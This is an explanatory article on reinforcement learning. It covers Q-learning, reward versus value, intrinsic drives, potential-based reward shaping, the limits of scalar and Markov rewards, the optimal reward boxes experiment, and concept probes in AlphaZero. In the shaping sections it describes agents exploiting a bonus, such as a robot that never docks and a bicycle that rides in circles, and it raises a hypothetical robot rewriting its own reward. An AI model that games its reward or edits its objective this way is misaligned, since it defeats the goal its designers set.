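# Agents that learn their own abstractions under a fixed reward signal

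## Reward signals, value functions and abstractions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The agent may be a program that plays a board game, the controller of a robot, or the part of an animal's brain that learns from reward. It acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts how it acts next time, without being shown the correct action.

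In the simplest cases, a designer supplies both the rule that produces the reward and a description of the world the agent learns in, such as a list of all the positions in a game. Some agents are given only the rule and must also learn the description, by working out which situations to treat as alike and which sequences of actions to treat as a single move. These learned simplifications are called abstractions.

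### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state *s* and the agent picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′*, with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives a reward signal *r*, a single number. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next.

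A cleaning robot has to travel from the hallway through the kitchen to its charger. The states are the places, and the actions are "forward", "back" and, in the kitchen, "dock". Moving between rooms yields a reward of −1 and docking yields +10. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. One example is "forward in the hallway, dock in the kitchen".

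The robot's objective is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes forward and then docks has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the return is −1 and the trip looks like a bad idea. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

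A value function estimates the return that will follow from a state or an action. The agent's other components serve largely to make this estimate accurate, because an agent with accurate values can act well by choosing the action with the highest value.

### One Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. After every step it corrects one of them:

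Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one made a step later with slightly more information.

Suppose the robot's current estimate for "forward" in the hallway is 2. In the kitchen, its estimates are 6 for "dock" and 1 for "back". It goes forward, receives a reward of −1 and arrives in the kitchen. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the better-informed estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The error is 4.4 − 2 = 2.4, so the new value is 2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 3.2. The estimate for "forward" rose despite the negative reward because the kitchen turned out to be better than the old estimate implied.

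Now the robot docks and receives 10. The episode ends there, so there is no future value to add. The error is 10 − 6 = 4, and the estimate for "dock" rises to 8. The reward at the charger affects the hallway estimate only through the kitchen estimate, so the hallway estimate rises on the next run, from 3.2 to 4.7. Over many runs, the dock and hallway estimates approach 10 and 8.

The agent also has to try the other actions to find out what they lead to. Under a common rule, ε-greedy, it takes a random action with some small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the estimates in a finite table converge to the values of the best possible policy.

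Because the formula takes a maximum, it values each action as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, even when the agent still picks one action in ten at random. In a standard test, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for falling. With Q-learning, the agent learns the short route along the edge and occasionally falls off. Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, and it learns a longer path away from the edge.

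### The reward, the reward signal and the value

People use "reward" for a drop of juice, for the number a learning algorithm receives, and for the pleasant expectation of juice. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, separates the first two. He adopts the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz's description of rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and reserves "reward signal" for the number. A component called the critic computes this number. An animal's critic is inside its nervous system, so the theory's "agent" is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and the rest of the body is part of the agent's environment.

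The same object can produce different reward signals. Water may trigger a large signal in a thirsty animal and hardly any in one that has just drunk. More generally, the reward value of a stimulus varies with the animal's internal state and experience (Schultz, 1997).

The reward signal and the value function often differ. A chess program typically receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Capturing the opponent's queen therefore brings no reward, but it can greatly raise the program's estimate of its chances of winning. If a designer rewarded captures directly, the program might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

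Schultz's laboratory produced the best-known biological case. Monkeys learned to press a lever after a light came on to get a drop of apple juice. Early in training, many of their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Later, these neurons responded to the light instead. In a follow-up task with two levers, a monkey that pressed the wrong one got no juice, and many dopamine neurons fired below their resting rate at about the time the juice would normally have come.

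The Q-learning arithmetic gives the same pattern. If the animal expects 10 and gets 10, the error is zero. If it gets nothing, the error is −10. If a light comes on without warning and raises the expected return from 0 to 9, the error is +9 before any juice appears. So the juice is the rewarding object, the light has acquired value, and the burst of dopamine behaves like the temporal-difference error, which is distinct from the reward signal. These terms are easily confused. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, attributes reward prediction errors to dopamine neurons and in the same passage describes them as emitting a "global reward signal". Dopamine also has other functions, and different groups of dopamine neurons respond differently, so a single number describes their activity only approximately.

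One reason for the confusion is that learned value can reinforce actions, as reward does. In the methods that Barto describes, an action that raises the predicted return is reinforced immediately, before any primary reward arrives. Psychologists call this effect secondary reinforcement. A light that predicts juice, for example, can train an animal much as juice does. But if juice never followed the light again, the prediction would decay with further learning, and the light would lose its effect.

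### What makes a reward fixed

A fixed reward is one whose rule the agent's learning does not change. One way to write the rule is

r = f(s, a, s′, m)

where *m* stands for whatever the agent has learned so far, including its memories and its predictions. Learning may change *m* as much as it likes. The reward is fixed as long as *f* stays the same. For many rules *m* plays no part: the cleaning robot gets +10 for docking on its first day and on its thousandth.

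A fixed reward formula can give different rewards for the same observation if it depends on the agent's own model, as a reward for surprise does. *Novelty is not surprise* defines surprise as a mismatch between an expected and an actual observation, and gives the example of coming home to find the fridge gone because a room-mate has sent it off for repair. (A reward prediction error is a mismatch between expected and actual reward, so an agent can be surprised even when it gets the reward it expected.) Suppose the reward is r = −log₂ p, where *p* is the probability that the agent's model assigned to what it then saw. If the model assigned the empty corner a probability of 1/16, the reward is 4. A few days later, when the probability has risen to 1/2, the same empty corner yields a reward of 1, and once the agent fully expects it, the reward is 0.

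An observer who tracked only the kitchen would conclude that the reward had drifted. There is no drift if the state includes the agent's knowledge, as it does in Barto's account, where memories and beliefs belong to the internal environment that the critic evaluates. Some rules of this kind eventually stop producing reward. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* distinguishes surprise from information gain, which is the improvement in an agent's model of the world. Information gain vanishes as experience accumulates, so an agent that keeps tossing a fair coin eventually learns almost nothing more about it, even though each toss remains mildly surprising.

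The reward would stop being fixed if learning could edit *f* itself, for example if the robot replaced the formula with one that gives a reward of 10 for looking at a wall. The textbook position rules this out by placing the reward computation outside the agent, "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily", because that computation defines the task. The blog essay *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* quotes this passage to reject it, and prefers to model the reward mechanism as part of the agent. That dispute is about where to draw the agent's boundary, and learning can be unable to rewrite a rule even if the rule is inside the agent's body and takes the agent's memory as input.

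### Abstractions over states and over time

A state abstraction is a mapping that groups many detailed states into fewer categories. For example, a driver deciding whether to stop can treat all red lights as the same, whether the lamp hangs over the road or stands on a pole, in rain or sunshine, even in a town the driver has never visited.

Abstraction over time does the same for actions. "Make coffee" covers filling the kettle, finding a filter and a few hundred hand movements, but someone planning a morning treats it as one item. Researchers often formalize such a unit as an option, which is a skill defined by a policy, a set of states where it can start, and a condition for stopping.

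Large worlds make both necessary. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions. A program that visited a million new positions every second would need about three million years to reach them all once, and a table of values needs more than one visit per entry. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s instead used a neural network, which applied what it learned from one position to similar ones. The program eventually matched the best human players.

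Long sequences slow learning in a different way. In a corridor 100 steps long, with a single reward at the far end and all values starting at zero, each successful run of one-step Q-learning extends the nonzero values back by one step, so the first step gets a value above zero only on the hundredth successful run. An agent that crosses the corridor in ten skills of ten steps each, and updates its values once per skill, needs ten runs. Updates that span several steps also help, even without skills. Barto adds that an agent can reuse its skills, combining and adjusting them for a new problem instead of starting again from elementary movements.

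Simplifying has a price, since a category can hide a difference that mattered. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz sets out the trade-off with a formula from Mark Ho and colleagues. In the notation of Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the worth of a simplified description *c* is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

that is, the expected utility of the best policy the agent can form with that description, minus the cost of computing with it. An agent that has to escape from a hedge maze may do best with a flat grid, because leaves and colors add cost and no useful guidance. For an agent with unlimited computation the cost term drops out, and so does this reason to simplify. Aronowitz accordingly restricts her argument to bounded agents, those with limited memory, computation and experience.

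### Tic-tac-toe with and without the score

Even tic-tac-toe has more than one possible state space. The obvious one contains only board positions. The agent plays O and chooses an empty square, X's reply determines the next state, and the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But two friends who play often may keep a running score, and Aronowitz points out that players tend to take more risks when they are ahead overall. An agent might therefore do better if its states included both the board and the score.

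Suppose that on a certain board O can either make a cautious move, which always leads to a draw, or set a trap, which wins if X falls for it and loses otherwise. X falls for the trap 90% of the time when leading in the overall score and 30% of the time when trailing, and X leads in half of the games. An agent that sees only the board uses one table entry for both cases, so its value for the trap settles near the average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2. That is higher than the draw's value of 0, so the agent sets the trap every time. An agent that also sees the score learns separate values, 0.8 and −0.4, so it sets the trap only when X is ahead and averages 0.4 per game from this position.

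The board alone also violates the Markov assumption here, because the history of earlier games helps to predict what X will do. Adding the score fixes this but makes the table much larger. Nine squares with three possible contents each allow at most 19,683 boards. Including a score from −10 to +10 increases the table to 413,343 entries, so the agent gets far less experience with each one. In a short series of games, an agent that tracks only the board could well perform better.

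Both agents face the same opponent and receive rewards under the same rule, but they play differently. Aronowitz takes this to mean that the state space determines which problem an agent is solving. A good objection is that an engineer can fix the reward first and then choose whatever categories serve it best, in which case the categories only pass on the reward's influence. For example, a machine that trims a hedge maze needs to register the height of the hedges, but one that only walks through it does not. Aronowitz accepts the objection for agents designed that way but denies it for humans, whose categories also come from language, the layout of places and values they have since given up. An agent that has a fixed reward but learns its categories from experience could resemble either case, so it remains open whether the reward or the categories determine what it does.

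## Why built-in drives are still ordinary reinforcement learning

An engineer who trains a backgammon program writes a reward for that one game, whereas an animal brings the same built-in drives, such as hunger and curiosity, to every problem. These drives fit the standard reinforcement learning model without any change to the algorithms if we draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the animal's body.

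### The critic inside the organism

Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divided the environment into an external part, which is the world outside the organism, and an internal part, which holds the organism's bodily condition, its memories and the critic.

Suppose the agent decides to reach for a berry. The internal environment turns the decision into muscle movements, which act on the external environment. The animal eats the berry, taste signals arrive and blood sugar rises. The critic converts both into a single number, say 0.8. The agent receives this number with the new state and updates its values. The critic converts a pat on the head into a number in the same way.

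The Q-learning formula uses the reward *r* regardless of its source. If the state is a pair s = (x, i), where *x* describes the outside world and *i* describes the body, one fixed rule can give a reward of 1 for food when the animal is hungry and 0.1 when it is full. As long as the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, the animal faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

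### When the reward depends on what the agent has learned

Some drives make the Markov condition hard to meet. In the 2004 design, the critic rewards an event, such as a light coming on, according to how poorly the agent's own model predicted it, so the reward shrinks as the event becomes familiar. If the state describes only the room, the process is not Markov, because the number of times the agent has already flicked the switch helps predict the next reward.

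Adding the agent's model to the state solves this problem. The room and the model together determine the reward, and the learning rule determines the model at the next step. But the state space becomes enormous. A model with 100 predicted probabilities, each stored to two decimal places, has more than 10²⁰⁰ possible settings, so the agent would almost never be in the same state twice.

Singh, Barto and Chentanez's algorithm stores values only for the states of the room, leaving the agent's learned model out of the state. The reward for an event shrinks as the agent learns to predict it, so the agent returns to a badly predicted event until the reward fades, then moves on. An agent whose state included the model could foresee that the tenth flick of a light switch would bring less reward than the first, but this one finds out only by flicking the switch. The usual proof that Q-learning converges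 does not cover this algorithm. The reduction to a standard reinforcement learning problem is therefore exact only for an agent whose state includes its own model.

### Bonuses that change the best policy

A drive is often added to another reward, as when a robot gets a bonus for exploring while it looks for its charger. The sum still defines a standard reinforcement learning problem, but the best policy may differ from the best one without the drive.

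The robot that moves between the hallway and the kitchen gets −1 per move and +10 for docking, with γ = 0.9. To encourage it, a designer adds a bonus of 5 each time it enters the kitchen. From the kitchen, docking at once still returns 10. Going back to the hallway gives −1 and returning to the kitchen now gives −1 + 5 = 4, so each round trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. Repeated forever, the trips add up to 2.6 / (1 − 0.81), or about 13.7, so the best policy is now to move back and forth and never dock. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. Their agent received a bonus for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

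In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that is safe in this respect. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The robot gains potential when it enters a promising state and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole run the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

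because every term except the first potential cancels. (The potentials must be bounded, and the potential of a final state must be zero.) Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their order stays the same. With a potential of 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the hallway, the returns from the kitchen are as follows.

| Reward | Dock at once | Go back and forth forever |
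|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −10 |
| Bonus of 5 for entering the kitchen | 10 | 13.7 |
| Potential-based bonus | 5 | −15 |

The potential-based bonus lowers both returns by 5. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any bonus on transitions without this form changes the best policy for some environment and reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

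A good potential can make learning much easier. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that if the potential equals the true value function, the new value function is zero everywhere. With the robot's potentials set to their true values of 8 and 10, going forward and docking both yield 0, while turning back from the kitchen yields −3.8, so the robot can recognize the mistake from the next reward alone.

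Rewards based on hunger and curiosity generally do not have this form. They add reward for certain experiences without subtracting it later, so they can change what the agent ought to do, much like the bonus for entering the kitchen.

### Which goals a reward can express

Any fixed reward defines a learning problem, but it is less obvious that every goal corresponds to some reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time.

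In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. They imagined a designer who can convey a task to an agent only through a reward. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

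One of their examples has two states and two actions. Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms whatever he does, and each room has a red and a green button. Alice wants him to press a different color in each room and does not mind which. The value of a policy is the sum of what it earns in the left room and what it earns in the right, so

V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green)

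Any reward that makes Alice's two acceptable policies optimal must also make the two unacceptable policies on the right optimal.

If the state records which button Bob pressed last, Alice can reward him for switching colors. "Always move in the same direction" similarly fails on a grid because a grid position does not include the previous move. So the goals that a reward can express depend partly on the categories in the state. Goals that no reward can express are fairly common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also showed that even when Alice can find a reward for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for built-in drives because they have to work in whatever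 environment an animal is born into.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences rank probability distributions over histories of observations and actions, and they must satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. |
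| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third prospect does not change their order. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience *t* before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. |

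The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, and they guarantee a utility *u* for whole histories. A reward follows at once, namely the amount by which each step raises the utility of the history so far. But computing it may take a complete memory of that history, which a bounded agent lacks. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory by ensuring that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

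where *t·h* is the history *h* with the experience *t* put before it. Alice's button task violates this axiom. Pressing red in the left room makes green better in the right room, and pressing green makes red better. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it.

Other critics doubt that a single reward number is enough. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute the thesis that reward maximization suffices for all of intelligence. They argue that animals and machines have conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum of these may never select a good compromise. For example, three taxi routes might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme routes gets a weighted average of at least 5, while the balanced route gets only 4.

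This is more a problem with weighted sums than with single-number rewards. A reward equal to the lower of the two totals, given at the end of the trip, would rank the balanced route first, although the state would have to include both totals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that similarly extends the standard framework to goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that how much the brain values food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. A fixed rule can handle that too if it takes hunger and thirst as inputs.

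Strict priorities are a harder case. Suppose an accident counts as −1,000,000 and arriving early as +1. A one-in-ten-million risk of an accident then lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, so the agent accepts it to arrive early. Raising the penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero, so no single number can express "safety first, whatever the gain". This preference violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops that axiom and shows that the reward then becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, using each later number only to break ties. Two numbers are enough when there is one infinitely bad outcome.

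So Vamplew and colleagues are right about strict priorities. The problem may be smaller in practice, because a large enough penalty will usually select the same policy in a finite environment that the designer fully knows. Few people have strict priorities anyway, since a person who always put safety first would never cross a road for pleasure. Some goals also violate completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward cannot encode incomparable goals, and someone torn between justice and mercy may have no ranking for a reward to represent.

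Abel and Ho stress that a reward number has no meaning by itself. A reward of 7 expresses a goal only through the preferences it implies, and different rewards can imply the same preferences, as the robot's two safe reward rules do. But rewards that express the same goal can be very different to learn from.

### The optimal reward framework

Evolution favors animals that leave descendants, but no animal gets a reward signal for each surviving grandchild. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related distinction between a terminal goal that operates across generations and the instrumental goals, such as regulating temperature, that serve it within a lifetime.

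Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, turned this separation into an optimization problem. A fitness function *F* scores a whole lifetime. The agent *A* never sees the score and simply learns from a reward *r*. The best reward for that agent is

r*_A = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} 𝔼_{W∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r), W⟩} [ F(h) ]

Here *W* is an environment drawn from a distribution *P*, and *h* is the lifetime that results when the agent learns from *r* in that environment. The formula averages fitness over lifetimes and environments, and selects the reward in R_A, the set of rewards the agent can compute, with the highest average. There are thus two searches, one for a reward that works across environments and one for a policy that suits a particular environment, which happens during each lifetime.

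The set R_A always includes a fitness-based reward, which directly rewards the agent's gains in fitness as they occur, so the best reward in the set can never do worse than that one. The researchers ran an experiment to find out whether it can do better.

### The boxes experiment

The environment is a 6 × 6 grid. Barriers with gaps divide it into four 3 × 3 rooms. Two boxes stand in different corners of the grid. The four corners allow six possible layouts, and each agent keeps the same layout for life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step, before the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and satiates it for one step, and the agent is hungry the rest of the time.

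The agents used ε-greedy Q-learning with a table of values and γ = 0.99. Their reward could depend on hunger and on the status of the two boxes, but not on location. Singh, Lewis and colleagues evaluated 54,000 such reward functions, with values between −1 and 1, and averaged each one's fitness over 200 sampled environments. In the "constant" condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the "step" condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

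| State | Constant: best reward | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best reward | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
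| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward led to more meals than the best fitness-based reward. The best reward function rewards opening boxes as well as eating. In the step condition, it does this by penalizing a hungry agent less when a box is half-open (−0.01) than in the other hungry states (−0.05).

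Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running between boxes works better because the trip takes fewer than 10 steps on average, while an open box takes an average of 10 steps to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they kept opening boxes instead of eating.

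The step condition shows most clearly why a reward for opening helps. For the first 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 at every step whatever it does. All its values approach −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, and it learns nothing about where to go. When food appears, it still has to learn that opening a box and then eating brings a reward. An agent that gets a higher reward for opening boxes has already learned how to reach them and only has to learn to eat. The reward for opening also comes a step earlier than the reward for eating, and the agent gets it even if it then fails to eat the food.

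Even the small negative rewards in the table affect performance. The agent did much worse with a reward of exactly 0 in all hungry states than with −0.005 or −0.01, although adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy here. This is probably because the agent's initial values are close to zero. With a small negative reward on each hungry step, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores.

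The experiment shows that such rewards can exist, but provides little evidence of how common they are. The researchers chose the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile, and they let rewards depend on the status of the boxes. The best of 54,000 rewards is also more likely to look good by luck than the best of the few fitness-based ones, though luck would not explain why the agents ran between the boxes. The result also does not justify adding bonuses by hand. Textbooks usually advise using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve and leaving the method to the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues still consider this good advice for designers, who do not usually test thousands of alternatives.

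### Why only bounded agents benefit

Suppose an agent knows the rules, the six layouts and when food will appear, and can compute the best policy for any reward. If its reward is the number of meals in its lifetime, it will be waiting at a box when the food arrives. By definition, it achieves the highest expected fitness possible with its senses and actions, so no other reward can improve on that. Q-learning would also learn the best policy from the simple fitness-based reward if food were always available and the agent lived long enough. The extra reward for opening boxes compensates for the agent's short life and its ignorance of the world.

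The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. Valuing only the number of descendants would be the best design for someone who fully understood how the world works. Without that understanding, a person does better in evolutionary terms by valuing steps along the way, such as eating and sex.

In a second experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, a bird searches three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid for a worm, which it can see only when standing on the same square. Each time it eats, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The limitation this time is the learned model the bird plans with. The model uses only the current observation, so the bird expects food where it has found food before. The researchers compared rewarding the bird only for eating with also rewarding it for actions it has not taken recently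 from the same state.

| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

When the bird is rewarded only for eating, it typically returns to a place where the worm is gone and gets stuck, so it does far worse than a bird that moves at random. The best combination of rewards puts a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating. This keeps the bird moving systematically through the corridors, although it does not correct the faulty model.

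Potential-based shaping could not have the same effect because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the policy that looks optimal under the bird's model is the one that gets stuck. In Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to starting with different initial values, whose influence fades with experience, but the bird needs to keep exploring all its life.

### No computational line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward

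Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsic when the activity is rewarding in itself. In the 1940s, Clark Hull developed an influential theory that largely excluded intrinsic motivation. He argued that reducing a bodily need is the primary reward, and that everything else, including exploration, becomes attractive through association with it.

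The evidence that Singh, Lewis and colleagues review suggests that the critic rewards exploration directly, as it rewards eating, rather than through a learned association with food. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any extrinsic reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach one. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploration with food. Exploration also keeps its appeal without repeated pairing with food or drink, whereas a learned association would fade.

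Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards both come from the critic, and both depend on the animal's internal and external environments, so they can't be separated by whether they come from outside or inside the animal. The intrinsic reward a monkey gets from a puzzle depends on an external object, and the extrinsic reward it gets from food depends on how full it is. In the boxes experiment, the 0.2 for a half-open box and the 0.7 for being satiated are entries in the same table, and the learning algorithm treats them identically.

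Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that no computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, and that they differ by degree in how directly the rewarded behavior contributes to fitness. Eating contributes more directly than opening boxes, and sex more directly than childhood play, though even sex does not guarantee descendants. Typical intrinsic rewards do often depend on internal information, such as how recently the animal did something. The researchers suggest this is because an animal's internal environment stays much the same across habitats, so evolution can rely on it.

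### Which categories the agent will form

Once the state includes the body and any memories the critic uses, a fixed reward rule and a discount factor determine which policies are best, and hunger and curiosity need no special algorithm. This reduction defines the learning problem, but it does not determine how a bounded agent will divide up the world while it looks for one of those policies. The optimal reward formula takes the agent *A* and its representation as given.

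In the boxes experiment, the researchers supplied the categories, giving each agent separate table entries for every square of the grid and every status of the boxes. An agent that treated each 3 × 3 room as a single state would have far fewer values to learn, but it could store only one best direction per room, and from some squares that direction leads into a barrier. It might need a different reward to do well. The reduction does not determine which of these representations of the grid an agent would learn if it had to learn its own.

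## What reward alone can teach

An agent can learn its own categories from the same errors that correct its value estimates. Such agents usually compute these estimates with a neural network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the result on. The units' outputs, called activations, are the agent's representation. When the agent predicts reward incorrectly, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights in every layer, so reward affects both how the agent encodes a situation and what it expects to follow.

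### How a prediction error shapes a representation

Suppose the cleaning robot's charger works only when its green light is on. Docking then yields 10 with the light on and 0 with it off. The robot also sees a window blind, which is open half of the time whatever the light does. If x₁ stands for the light and x₂ for the blind, each either +1 or −1, a very small network could estimate the value of docking as

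V = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The prediction error δ is the reward minus V. After each attempt, the algorithm changes each weight by αδx, where *x* is the input that the weight multiplies. In this example, *b* stays at 5, the average reward, and both weights start at zero. On the first attempt with the light on, δ is +5 and x₁ is +1, so w₁ rises by 5α. With the light off, δ and x₁ are both negative, so w₁ rises again. The weight for the blind, w₂, goes up about as often as it goes down, so it stays near zero. Once w₁ reaches 5, every prediction is correct and learning stops.

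In a deeper network, a unit between input and output computes a feature, h = ux, and the value depends on that feature through another weight, V = b + wh. The algorithm now changes u by αδwx. This change is zero if the prediction was already correct or if w is zero, in which case the value does not depend on the feature. Backpropagation, the standard training method, repeats this calculation layer by layer from the output back to the input.

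A network learns a distinction from reward only if the distinction helps it predict the return or choose an action. Choosing an action can require telling apart two equally good situations, such as a charger on the left and a charger on the right, because they call for different moves.

Reward can also teach the wrong distinction. If the blind happens to be open whenever the light is on, both weights grow to 2.5, and the reward cannot separate the two until the robot encounters a lit charger behind a closed blind. An agent can acquire wrong goals this way. A network may also carry information it did not learn from reward, because even random starting weights pass on much of the input. Finding out what reward has taught a network therefore requires comparing it with an untrained one.

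### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network estimates the game's result and gives a probability for each move. A search uses both outputs to look ahead and choose moves. The network then trains to predict the game's result and the moves the search selected. Game results are the only reward, but the program also searches using the exact rules of each game, and most agents don't have exact rules for their environments.

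McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside this network. They took some of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a piece attacks two others at once. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the concept from the 16,384 activations of a single layer:

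prediction = w·z + b

Here *z* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights, most of which training pushed to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turned the result into a probability. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the concept on its own from the positions of the pieces. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average.

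The probe for Stockfish's overall score of a position did very badly early in training, but from 64,000 steps onward it reached an r² above 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers. Many other concepts, including whether the opponent threatens checkmate, became readable from about 32,000 steps. A few, mostly about pawns, never did. Some, such as the overall measure of threats, were easier to read in early layers than in later ones, perhaps because the network uses them as intermediate results.

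The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's own value estimates from the differences in piece counts. The weights approached the conventional values of the pieces after about 128,000 steps. King safety and mobility began to matter later than material did. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of the program before he had seen these results. He too found that the program learned about material first, evaluating it crudely at 16,000 steps and well at 32,000, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

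McGrath and colleagues also found a pattern in the probes' errors. They examined the positions where the prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favorable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for a capture in progress because its search continues until the exchange is over, whereas AlphaZero's network has to predict more of the exchange.

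The same reward sometimes produced different preferences. In two of four training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the network gave the Berlin defense about 90% of the probability as a reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. In the other two, it gave the Berlin less than 8% and preferred a pawn move. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally, so the reward differed little between them.

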